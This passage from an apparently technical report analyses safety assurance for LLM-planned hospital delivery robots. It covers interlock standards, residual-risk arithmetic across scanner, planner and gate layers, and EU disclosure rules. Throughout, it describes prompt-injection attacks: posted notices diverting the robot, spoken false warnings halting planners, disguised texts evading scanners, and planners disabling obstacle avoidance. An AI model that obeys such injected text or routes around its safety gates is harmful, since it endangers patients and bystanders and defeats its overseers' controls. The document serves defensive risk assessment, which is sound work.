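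Engineers demonstrate level d by calculation rather than by running a robot for three million hours. They calculate the figure from the components' failure rates, how the components back each other up, and the share of faults that self-tests detect. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) does this with Markov models, in which a system moves between working and failed states at given rates. According to a summary of the ISO draft, these rates are assumed to be constant, and users must check whether that assumption fits their system.

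### What ISO 10218 asks of robots

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, applies these grades. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions and the 2025 edition more than 20. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d with Category 3, a design in which no single fault disables the function. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition largely drops this general rule, and Part 2 in particular lists a level for each function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives two alternatives to the old minimum, either SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault or SIL 2 with fewer than $4.43\times10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour (about one in 258 years).

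Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 its installation. Mitsubishi Electric explains that Part 2 sorts safety functions into required ones, such as the emergency stop, optional ones, such as slowing down near people, and conditional ones. ANSI lists other changes in Part 1, including two classes of robot with different functional safety requirements, and a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. IDEC also reports new clauses on cybersecurity and on a single point of control.

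ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, airborne robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a hospital's delivery robot. The hospital can still ask its supplier for the performance level of each safety function, but it can't assume that a level set for a factory cell suits a corridor with patients in it.

### Random faults, attacks and write access

The failure rates describe parts that wear out or break at random. If someone raises the limit in a safely limited speed function from 0.3 to 1.5 metres per second, the hardware enforces the new limit just as reliably. Two independent channels rarely break in the same hour, but an attacker with the configuration password can quickly change both. The failure rates also leave out design mistakes. *GURU* notes that, in nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern, and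 that the established defence is to use different designs. An attacker who finds such a fault can trigger it at any time.

A performance level is useful evidence of protection against a hijacked planner only if the planner cannot change the safety function. The theorem by Wan and colleagues includes this as its "no bypass" assumption, under which the planner can reach the motors only through the filter. The Unitree robot dog that BT6 attacked had a separate command for switching off obstacle avoidance. If a planner can issue a command like that, a prompt injection can remove the protection and then cause a collision.

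The planner may need to read the safety controller's status to explain why the robot has stopped. It should not be able to change limits, mute sensors, load new safety software or restart the robot after an emergency stop. Requests to go slower are mostly harmless. A separate safety processor with its own sensors and no network connection back from the planner is easier to defend than a protected file on the planner's computer, especially when the planner is a coding agent with access to the file system. Maintenance staff need to change limits and can do so with a physical key or a signed configuration, though stolen maintenance credentials would still defeat this protection.

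### Harmless trips and deliberate stops

Even a perfect interlock would let the robot carry the medicine to Station 103, so mission authorisation has to prevent that. An interlock also cannot protect against unwanted stops, because it works by stopping the robot. Anyone can block a robot by standing in front of it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies a less conspicuous method, in which short spoken safety warnings reach the planner through its audio channel. The warnings contain no harmful request, and the planner halts because it treats them as real. A hidden loudspeaker could affect one robot, but an attacker who compromised a cloud speech-to-text service could stop a whole fleet.

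Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot with 25 possible actions. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, its current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. They tested 15 warnings in English and Chinese on Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They counted both hard stops and disruptions of any kind, which also included needless calls for human help and replies that acknowledged the warning without continuing the task. Without a warning, undefended models stopped less than 0.5% of the time.

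They also tried six protective instructions in the system prompt. The table gives results for the five most effective warnings, averaged over the four models.

| Instruction to the planner | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant prompt | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Continue cautiously and ask the operator | 24% | 53% |
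| Reason through four checks | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Require three warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the instructions changed the form of the disruption without removing it. That fits Qwen, which rarely halted when told to ignore audio but was still disrupted in 98% of trials, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning. It fits Gemini less well, since the same instruction cut its disruption from 77% to 5%. The size of the effect on Qwen is also uncertain. Steinberg and Gal put the 98% figure 31.5 points above the rate without an attack, which implies that Qwen stalled about two thirds of the time without one, but elsewhere they give 59.8% as its highest rate without an attack.

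When instructed to ignore audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of hazard warnings. No tested instruction enabled the models to reliably distinguish false warnings from real ones, which can use the same words. Telling the planner to obey only registered voices had little effect, presumably because a transcript contains no voice to check.

Several different warnings were generally more effective than one warning repeated. Hard-stop rates ranged from 79% (InternVL) to 98% (Gemini) with three different warnings, and from 29% to 80% with three repeats of one warning. Variety was about 1.0 to 2.7 times as effective as repetition in these results, not two to four times as the paper's introduction states. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sensors, but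 they all came through one microphone.

The effect could also build up during a conversation. In four-turn exchanges with the ordinary prompt, warnings caused hard stops in 24% of turns for GPT-5-Nano and 87% for Qwen, and some disruption in 46% and 99.5%, respectively. Removing Qwen's safety training barely changed its overall rate of hard stops, from 13.8% to 14.5%, so less cautious models are not an obvious solution. Keeping the operator's instructions in a separate text channel reduced hard stops over all warnings and prompts to between 2% and 4%, compared with 5% to 14% when the operator also spoke through the audio channel.

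These tests measured the model's decisions only in simulation, and the models are well behind the current frontier. Steinberg and Gal tested only changes to the prompt. They recommend checking voices before transcription and using hardware interlocks or separate classifiers for safety decisions. An interlock could help indirectly. If independent sensors already stop the robot for people and overheating motors, it is less risky for the planner to respond to an unidentified voice by slowing down and asking. Hazards that no sensor covers would still depend on someone's spoken warning.

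### When stopping is the hazard

For the delivery robot, a false stop mainly delays medicine, which can still harm a patient. Stopping other robots can be more immediately dangerous. A drone that loses motor power falls, and so does a legged robot that needs power to balance. An arm that stops while lifting a patient may leave them suspended, and a robot that stops in a fire door blocks the way out.

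Kim and colleagues tested a task in which the robot could fail by staying still. Their robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, so an emergency stop would have left the pan on the heat. A learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to do so in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

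Engineers have to choose a safe state for each machine and situation. Machinery standards distinguish cutting power at once (safe torque off), braking under power before cutting it, and braking with the power left on. Leaving the power on would suit a balancing robot better than safe torque off, if its control software still works. In a Simplex design, a verified controller could land a drone or lower a load. Jäger and colleagues propose having several safe controllers, which would let the choice depend on where the robot is. Each extra recovery manoeuvre needs its own verification and trustworthy sensors.

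The safety proof by Hafez and colleagues does not cover these robots, because it assumes that a stopped robot stays safe indefinitely. If a false warning makes a humanoid cut its motor power on a staircase, the deployer should count the result as an unsafe command, even though the attacker only asked for a stop.

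## Combining the layers into one residual risk figure

A hospital may know how often its scanner misses an attack and how often its gate accepts a bad action without knowing how often an attack gets past both. An event tree is the usual way to work this out. It starts from one event, here an attempt to divert the robot, and splits in two at each layer, depending on whether that layer stops the attack. The path on which no layer stops the attack ends in harm.

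### The event tree

Suppose someone has put up the notice about Station 103. Let $M$ mean that the scanner misses it, $C$ that the planner complies, $G$ that the gate accepts the resulting action, and $H$ that the interlock fails to prevent the harm. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{attempt}) = P(M)\,P(C\mid M)\,P(G\mid M,C)\,P(H\mid M,C,G).$$

Each factor is conditional on all the earlier failures. The gate's factor, for example, is the share of bad actions it accepts among those from attacks that got past the scanner and manipulated the planner. The equation is always true in this form. A tester who measures each layer separately gets $P(M)$, $P(C)$, $P(G)$ and $P(H)$ instead. In general, their product is correct only if the failures are independent, so that getting past one layer doesn't change an attack's chances at the next.

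The interlock's factor depends on the outcome. For a wrong delivery it is 1, because driving to Station 103 breaks no motion limit. For a collision, it is the probability that the protective function is broken when someone needs it. Performance levels give failures per hour, which must be converted to this probability. If a function fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ and staff discover the fault only at a test every $T$ hours, the function is broken for about a fraction $\lambda T/2$ of the time. At the upper limit of level d with a yearly test, that is $10^{-6}\times 8{,}760/2$, or 0.4%. This figure covers only random faults. If an attacker can feed the function false readings, the factor may be close to 1.

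The last way to split the risk figure is by severity. A wrong delivery may delay a nurse by five minutes or cause a patient to miss a dose, and combining these outcomes requires someone to decide how many minutes of delay equal a missed dose. Listing a separate probability for each outcome avoids that decision.

### A worked total

The example below is illustrative. Its rates come from two studies with different planners and attacks, and neither study ran these layers together.

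| Branch | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Planner complies | 60% | 36 of 60 adaptive attacks on Qwen2.5 7B (Chepuri and Srivastava) |
| Scanner misses | 10.2% | 58 of 570 runs with disguised texts (Dorzhiev) |
| Gate accepts | 2.7% | Upper bound from no acceptances in 109 proposals (Chepuri and Srivastava) |
| Interlock does not prevent it | 100% | A wrong delivery breaks no motion limit |

The product is $0.60\times0.102\times0.027 = 0.17\%$, or about one attempt in 600. With no credit for the scanner, it is $0.60\times0.027 = 1.6\%$, or about one in 60.

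The smaller figure counts the planner's resistance twice, because the 10.2% already includes it and is then multiplied by 60%. Using the scanner's own miss rate of 26% raises the total to 0.43%. The units also don't match, because the attacker in Chepuri and Srivastava's adaptive trials could revise the injected text after seeing the planner's response, whereas each of Dorzhiev's runs was a single try.

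Across Chepuri and Srivastava's four compliance rates, from 18% to 83%, the total without the scanner ranges from 0.5% to 2.2%.

### Upper bounds for every term

The 0.17% figure combines two estimates with one upper bound, so it has no confidence level. To get one, a tester can replace every term with an upper bound. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each is wrong, whether or not the tests were independent. Three 95% bounds therefore hold together with at least 85% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs about 98.3%.

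| Term | Count | Bound at 95% each | Bound at 98.3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner complies | 36 of 60 | 71% | 73% |
| Scanner misses | 5 of 19 | 48% | 53% |
| Gate accepts | 0 of 109 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Product | | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Joint confidence | | At least 85% | At least 95% |

The product of 1.4% is eight times the original 0.17%, and little of that increase comes from the planner. Dropping the scanner and using 97.5% bounds for the other two terms gives 2.4%. Dropping the planner as well leaves the gate's own 95% bound of 2.7%, which is only 0.3 percentage points higher, and the hospital no longer needs to know how reliably its planner follows instructions.

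Joint confidence covers only sampling error. It doesn't establish that the layers are independent, and it assumes that the trials within each test are independent. Doubt about the trials' independence matters far more than anything else in the calculation. If the gate's 109 proposals amount to only five independent trials, its bound is 45%, and the total without the scanner is about 27%.

A tester can avoid multiplying the layers' failure rates by attacking the assembled robot and counting the attacks that succeed. In Chepuri and Srivastava's 240 attack runs, no unauthorised action got past the gate. That result gives an upper bound of 1.2% for the planner and gate together, though the bound applies to a mixture of two planners. Confirming 0.17% this way would take about 1,800 independent runs without a failure.

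### Failures that overlap

Dorzhiev's counts suggest that scanner and planner failures are not independent. The planner in that test, Llama-3.3-70B, obeyed all three undisguised wordings every time. It obeyed the five disguised texts that passed the scanner in 58 of 150 runs, or 39%. Heavy disguise also seems to make a text harder for the planner to follow, which helps the defender. Dorzhiev did not try the 14 blocked texts on an unprotected planner, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

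However, an attacker would keep only the texts that work. One of the five passed the scanner and succeeded in all 30 runs, so the scanner and this planner together would not stop an attacker who had found that text.

A common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several layers at once, can arise in several ways:

- **One model as planner and judge.** A text that deceives the planner may deceive a judge running on the same model. Dorzhiev acknowledges a circular dependency in using one language model to guard another. The overlap need not be complete. The filter's judge, Llama-3-8B, flagged every disguised attack that reached it, although as a planner the same model always obeyed two of the three undisguised wordings.
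- **A shared world model.** If planner, safety gate and collision filter all use the same falsified range readings, the planner proposes a bad movement, and both checks approve it.
- **A shared network.** A program that can publish velocities skips the scanner, the planner and the gate. The tree above has no branch for this, so it needs a separate path. If 1% of attackers can take that path, the total rises from 0.17% to about 1.2%.

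Reliability engineers often represent common causes with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a layer's failures that also defeat another layer. For two layers with failure probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2$, a simple version is

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx c + (p_1-c)(p_2-c), \qquad c=\beta p_2.$$

Applied to the scanner and gate in the illustrative example, with the planner still at 60%, it gives:

| $\beta$ | Total per attempt |
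|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.17% |
| 10% | 0.31% |
| 50% | 0.88% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 1.6% |

For duplicated hardware, engineers commonly use common-cause values between 1% and 10%, based on experience and on how well the designers have separated the two channels. There is no comparable record for a scanner and a gate under attack, and an attacker deliberately looks for a single cause that defeats both, so even the 10% used for hardware would not be a cautious estimate.

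One bound needs no value for $\beta$. All the layers cannot fail together more often than the most reliable one fails alone:

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le \min(p_1,p_2,\ldots,p_n).$$

For rates of 60% for the planner, 10.2% for the scanner and 2.7% for the gate, the bound is 2.7%, about 16 times the product. This example allows a slightly lower bound of 1.6%, the product of the planner and gate rates. Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate only on actions from planners that had complied, so its 2.7% is already conditional on compliance, and multiplying the two rates does not assume that the planner and gate are independent. The last row of the table gives the same 1.6%. Leaving the scanner out of the calculation is equivalent to assuming that it misses every command the gate misses.

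### How often somebody will try

The probabilities so far are per attempt, so a yearly figure also needs the number of attempts per year. With ten attempts a year, the 1.6% path would produce a wrong delivery about once in six years and the 0.17% path about once in 60. With a thousand, the 1.6% path would produce about 16 a year.

Engineers cannot estimate the number of attempted attacks the way they estimate brake failures, because attempts depend on who is angry, what attackers could gain and what they have read. Instructions posted online could raise the count from zero to hundreds in a week. The number of attempts and their success rate may also be linked, because stronger protection may discourage casual attackers and leave fewer attempts by better-prepared people.

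It is still reasonable to try to estimate how often attacks will be attempted, because without a frequency the hospital cannot compare an attack with a fall or a dispensing error, or decide which to spend money on. It can get part of the way by working backwards from a rate it would tolerate. If it would tolerate one diverted delivery in ten years, it could accept about six attempts a year on the 1.6% path or about 60 on the 0.17% path. Security staff can then judge whether six attempts a year in a public corridor is plausible, which is easier than estimating the frequency from scratch.

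Reporting risk per attempt leaves out how often attacks occur. That makes test results comparable, but a small percentage can mislead if one attacker gets many tries. Assuming an attack with a stated number of tries accounts for this. If each independent try has a 1.6% chance of success, an attacker with 30 tries has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.17% per try, that chance is 5%. The drawback is that a robot nobody wants to attack gets the same figure as an obvious target.

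Threat scenarios go further by specifying the attacker's access and aim, which determines which layers deserve credit.

| Scenario | Layers that count | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor posts an unrehearsed notice | Scanner, planner and gate | About 0.4% |
| A visitor has rehearsed on the same scanner and planner | Gate | Up to 2.7% |
| A program falsifies range readings to stop the robot | Possibly none, since a gate will normally allow a stop | Close to 100% |
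| A program publishes velocities on an open network | Interlock, for collisions only | Close to 100% for movement within its limits |

The first two figures are illustrative, like the totals above. The scenarios differ by a factor of more than 200, so an average over them would mostly reflect a guess about the mix of attackers. The table is more useful, although it can omit a scenario nobody thought of.

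### Layer of protection analysis and assurance cases

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a simplified event tree from the process industries. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) adapts it to systems that attackers can reach. In that paper's symbols, $\lambda_i$ is the yearly likelihood of initiating event $i$, $P[\mathcal{L}_i]$ is the probability that all protection layers fail after it, and TMEL is the target mitigated event likelihood. The basic LOPA test is then

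$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,P[\mathcal{L}_i] \le \text{TMEL}.$$

*Cyber LOPA* takes $\lambda_i$ from reliability data and the target from corporate policy. Reliability data can show how often a valve sticks but not how often someone forges a notice, so the inequality doesn't solve the frequency problem.

LOPA's rules about credit are more useful here than its arithmetic. A layer counts only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. If a plant's ordinary controller causes the upset, engineers give that controller no credit for stopping it. Likewise, when the initiating event is a hijacked planner, the planner's safety training gets no credit, and neither does a judge running on the same model. A gate that relies on the planner's map gets no credit against errors in the map. A hospital can apply these rules to each scenario without a value for $\lambda_i$.

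An assurance case presents the figure as part of a written argument. The top claim might be that a visitor's notice diverts the robot in fewer than 3% of attempts. Narrower claims support it, for example that no command reaches the motors without passing the gate and that the signed missions match what operators meant. Each needs evidence, such as a test, proof or inspection, and a statement of its assumptions. The argument can also include concerns that multiplying the layers' failure rates leaves out, such as doubts about whether the gate's trials were independent.

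The main objection is that people who build an assurance case usually want it to succeed. After an RAF Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. Defenders reply that a written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge. That helps only if the hospital pays someone to challenge the argument and lets them delay the launch.

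### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the conditional factors measurable. Each layer gets a contract with an assumption about its input and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

In their example, a care-home robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A user layer checks the plan against permissions and policy before the robot looks at its surroundings. An operational layer then checks whether present conditions are ones the robot is certified for, and blocks Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the motion and holds the robot when a resident enters the corridor. If $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, and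 the other factors are conditional on the guarantees before them,

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U\;p_{O\mid U}\;p_{F\mid OU}.$$

Illustrative values of 95%, 94% and 96% multiply to 85.7%. If a tester knows only the three separate rates, 95%, 90% and 92%, the guaranteed minimum for the combined rate is $0.95+0.90+0.92-2$, or 77%.

Here a run is safe only if every layer succeeds, because each checks something the others cannot, whereas in the event tree for the notice an attack succeeds only if every layer fails. If two layers tend to fail in the same runs, fewer runs contain a failure, so $P(\text{safe})$ rises. In the event tree, the same overlap lets more attacks get past every layer. A deployer has to decide which structure fits each hazard before combining any rates.

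One of the paper's formulas is wrong and could overstate safety. Bensalem and colleagues start from the 77%, add the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and call the result, 83.0%, a lower bound. Their own exact figure for the same inputs is 82.6%. The formula gives an upper bound because it counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pair probabilities gives a valid lower bound of 81%. The chain rule should also give 82.6%, but it gives 85.7% because the example's conditional rates and joint failure rates are inconsistent.

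These errors leave the basic proposal intact, but estimating the factors is hard. Each step of a run depends on earlier steps, so the usual formulas for independent samples do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their bounds as targets for certification, not certificates ready for use. In response to the complaint that three checks take too long, they limit the scheme to agents that plan over longer periods than the checks need. They do not cover agents that influence one another. An adaptive attacker is also a problem, because the probabilities in a contract describe a particular distribution of runs, which the attacker can change.

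### ProbGuard's learned state model

An event tree treats an attack as one pass through the layers, but a robot may read the same notice many times. ProbGuard's state model can represent this repetition. Suppose that in each planning cycle a robot near the notice has a 2% chance of turning towards the wrong station, an 8% chance of leaving the notice behind and a 90% chance of staying in view of it. The chance $x$ that it eventually turns towards the wrong station satisfies $x = 0.02+0.90x$, so $x$ is 20%.

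ProbGuard makes this kind of calculation from the robot's current state and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In Wang and Wei's household tests, the agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Halting it whenever the predicted probability of safety fell below 90% reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it plan again reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. On safe runs in a driving simulator, a 30% threshold raised no false alarms, while a 50% threshold raised them in 75% of cases.

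ProbGuard's predictions assume that the future depends only on the current symbolic state. If the state omits something important, such as a hostile sentence saved in memory, more data won't correct the error. Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but their analysis requires at least 185 for the weaker of two statistical guarantees and between 530 and about 100,000 for the stronger one in household tasks. They reply that the monitor worked well in practice with 30. That is a good reason to use ProbGuard as an alarm, which can be useful even when its probabilities are somewhat off, but it does not justify copying those probabilities into a residual risk figure. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour with the monitor running is better evidence for that figure.

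### From a figure to a decision

The deployer decides by comparing the residual risk figure with a limit, preferably one set before seeing the results. If the upper confidence bound is below the limit, the deployer accepts the risk. If the lower confidence bound is above the limit, the deployer rejects the design. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the deployer tests more or adds protection.

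Suppose the hospital allows a 1% chance of diversion per attempt by a visitor with a notice. The original figure of 0.17% meets this limit, but the 1.6% figure without the scanner and the joint upper bound of 1.4% do not. The decision would then depend on a scanner that one reusable text can defeat. It would be better to test the gate on about 190 more independent proposals. If the gate rejected them all, its own bound would fall below 1%, and the system would meet the limit without relying on the scanner.

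A total can also hide a fault that is unacceptable even when the average risk is low. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with language models that advise chemical plant operators. Its evaluator applies five hard checks to each proposed action, covering the record itself, the evidence, the hazard, authority and procedure, and the physical consequences. An action that fails any check gets no overall score, so usefulness cannot make up for a missing permission. In one distillation-column case, the adviser lacks the authority to act directly and must escalate instead.

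A hospital could treat its robot the same way. Before looking at any total, it could require that the planner cannot change the interlock's limits and that no unauthenticated program can reach the motors. A reviewer can read and dispute these written conditions more easily than a weight used to calculate a total. The conditions may still only reflect the judgement of whoever wrote them. ADMITBench has only two plant profiles, both from one project that includes the company Refiant, and Misra and colleagues state that passing is not permission to deploy and does not replace LOPA.

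### Changes that invalidate the figure

A residual risk figure applies to one configuration at one site. Bensalem and colleagues note that the structure of their contracts carries over when the model changes, but testers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The same applies to an event tree.

| Change | What needs new evidence | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Planner model | Compliance, and how reliably the parser handles its output | Gate decisions on identical structured actions; interlock |
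| Prompt | Compliance, and anything a judge shares with the planner | Gate and interlock |
| Tools or skills | The gate's policy, new input channels and possible bypasses | Interlock, if the tool cannot reach it |
| Site | Scenarios, map, false alarms, stopping distances | Compliance with the same texts |
| Scanner or gate rules | That layer's rate and its overlap with the others | Interlock |

A small change can have a large effect. Dorzhiev used one system prompt for all five models and warns that different wording could change how vulnerable they are. A new tool can also defeat a gate whose code has no faults, if the old policy does not cover what the tool can do. The provider of a cloud planner may change the model without the hospital noticing, so the hospital needs a fixed version or a contract that requires notice. Repeating a small set of attacks every week would catch only large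 changes.

A residual risk figure can become invalid even if the robot doesn't change. Once somebody publishes a wording that the scanner misses, the miss rate for that wording is 100% at every hospital with the same scanner. A hospital can keep its figure if the figure assumes no risk reduction from the scanner or planner, unless the new wording also produces an action that the gate accepts.

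## What laws and standards require deployers to disclose

A hospital can tell people only what it knows about its robot, and most of that comes from the companies that built it. The most detailed disclosure duties therefore require manufacturers to inform deployers. Deployers' own duties are much more limited. Nearly all the duties on either side concern injuries, so they mostly don't cover a package delivered to Station 103.

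### Who owes what to whom

These are the main duties in the European Union as of December 2026:

| From | To | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Robot manufacturer or integrator | Documentation of what a general-purpose model can and cannot do |
| Robot manufacturer | Integrator | Assembly instructions, if the robot is not yet a complete machine |
| Manufacturer or integrator | Deployer | Instructions for use, including residual risks |
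| Manufacturer or integrator | Authority | Technical documentation on request, and notice of dangerous products |
| Deployer | Worker | Information about risks at work and the measures against them |
| Deployer | Authority | Reports of certain accidents and serious security incidents |
| Deployer | Bystander | Nothing specific about the robot's residual risk |

The first row comes from the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them for companies that build on them. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, the formats it accepts and its training data, but it does not have to include an attack success rate. An integrator who wants that figure has to negotiate for it or measure it.

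Most of the middle rows come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Under it, a hospital that builds a robot for its own use is the manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties. So does an integrator who combines several machines so that they work as one, or anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot already in use. The definition of "substantial modification" explicitly includes digital changes.

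Suppose the hospital replaces the planner with a cheaper model that follows hostile notices more often. This is a substantial modification only if the maker did not plan for such changes and the replacement creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new protective devices that involve changes to the robot's safety control system, or new measures for stability or mechanical strength. A planner that sends the robot to the wrong station more often, at the same speed and with the same interlocks, would probably not meet this test. Nobody would then have to reissue the residual risk information, although the old attack success rate no longer applies.

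Bystanders are entitled to the least information. Manufacturers must fit a sound or light signal if a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people. Under the AI Act, people who interact directly with an AI system must generally be able to tell that it is one. Neither rule requires anyone to tell bystanders how easily someone could redirect the robot.

### Residual risks in the instructions for use

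The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has nearly the same wording on residual risk. Sellers can go on supplying machines after that date if they reached the market lawfully under the Directive.

The Machinery Regulation has the same order of priorities as ISO 12100, with information for users last. The manufacturer must tell users about any risks caused by shortcomings in the protective measures. The instructions for use must cover the remaining risks, the measures the user should take and any training operators need. The machine itself must carry the necessary warnings. Digital instructions must stay online for the machine's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years.

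None of these provisions requires a numerical estimate of risk. A manufacturer has to consider probability when assessing a risk, but the instructions only have to include "information about the residual risks", and a sentence warning that text near the robot may affect its route would arguably be enough. Even that warning may be optional if the only result is that a package goes to the wrong desk and no one is injured.

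The same list of contents is much stricter about noise. The manufacturer has to give sound levels and their uncertainties, and describe the operating conditions and measuring method. For machines that emit hazardous substances, the manufacturer can include details such as how effective the filter is and what keeps it effective. A hospital may therefore learn how much dust a filter catches, but it has no comparable right to know how many attacks a scanner detects. This is presumably partly because engineers have agreed on ways to measure noise but not yet on ways to measure attacks.

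The manufacturer's technical documentation contains more, including the risk assessment and test reports. A miss rate measured during development would belong there. The manufacturer keeps this file for at least ten years and has to show it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, but the hospital has no right to see it.

Two smaller provisions could also matter. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, so a manufacturer cannot advertise complete protection if the manual lists gaps. A safety component, which can be pure software, is a product in its own right if a company sells it separately to fulfil a safety function. A scanner sold this way would need its own instructions and account of residual risks. The vendor can avoid these requirements by selling the same program as a security tool with no safety function, which is how most scanners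 are already sold.

### Attacks, logs and self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Directive has no explicit requirement about deliberate attacks. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Research on hostile signs and speech has already been published, so a manufacturer could hardly call such an attempt on a language-model robot unforeseeable. Because the attempt must lead to a hazardous situation, the requirement covers a notice that sends the robot into a stairwell but probably not one that sends it to the wrong nurse.

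A section headed "Protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for the machine's compliance and to protect them adequately. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software or configuration. The section covers falsified laser readings that feed a protective stop well, but it covers attacks by printed notice poorly. A notice changes no software or settings, so the robot could comply fully and keep no evidence of the attack.

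Stricter rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". This is the closest the Regulation comes to prohibiting unauthorised commands, because it covers the task as well as the space. A trip to Station 103 is arguably beyond the task of delivering to Station 101, even if the robot never leaves the corridor.

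It is unclear whether a language-model planner is "self-evolving". Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, which suggests that it is not, but its behaviour changes with the prompt and with earlier text the robot has stored, and nobody wrote its rules by hand. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European industry associations complained that the term's meaning had not been settled. They originally asked to delay the AI provisions until at least 24 months after official guidance was completed, but dropped that request in their second paper without giving a reason.

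The industry associations still asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that manufacturers would otherwise face two compliance cycles, one for machinery and another for the Cyber Resilience Act, with too few security experts for either. IBF Solutions reports that the associations estimate the cost at more than €1 million per platform architecture, and up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that companies had known about the hazards of remote access for years, and that more time would not lead unprepared companies to prepare. The EU's July 2026 amendment kept the date at 20 January 2027.

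The Regulation also requires logs that would be useful for estimating failure rates. For self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and that data must be kept for a year. Records of interventions and of uploaded safety software must be kept for five years. But both exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies, and the Regulation gives neither the deployer nor an injured worker any right to read them.

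The Machinery Regulation's recording duty addresses part of a complaint by two trade unionists, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. They also write that the Regulation contains nothing equivalent to the AI Act's obligations. That is somewhat overstated, at least if the brake counts as self-evolving, because the recording duty would then apply. They are right about the driver, however, because the record would go to the authority.

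### When a robot falls under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, rewrote the first condition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

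A robot maker could argue that the planner is not a safety component, because it only automates deliveries and a separate interlock prevents collisions whatever the planner does. An opponent could answer that a planner which sends a heavy robot towards people endangers them when it fails, even if another safeguard usually stops the robot. The maker's argument looks stronger where the interlock is independent and well tested. It would be hard to deny that the planner is a safety component if nothing else keeps the robot away from a staircase.

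The planner may not meet the second condition, which is that the product must require outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. A neural network that detects people and triggers the brakes could qualify. A planner that chooses destinations above a conventional interlock probably would not, and the manufacturer could then assess the robot itself. On that reading, the hospital's planner isn't high-risk, and the AI Act's provisions on instructions and attack resistance don't apply to it. The Commission can add categories to the list of machinery that requires outside assessment, and one ground for doing so is uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risk.

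### What the 2026 amendment changed for machinery

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly even to a high-risk system in a machine. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act's first annex, and for products listed there, only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions apply in full. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

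The amendment lists which articles those acts have to reflect. For disclosure, these are the ones that matter:

| AI Act article | Duty | On whom | Must the machinery rules reflect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Provider | Yes |
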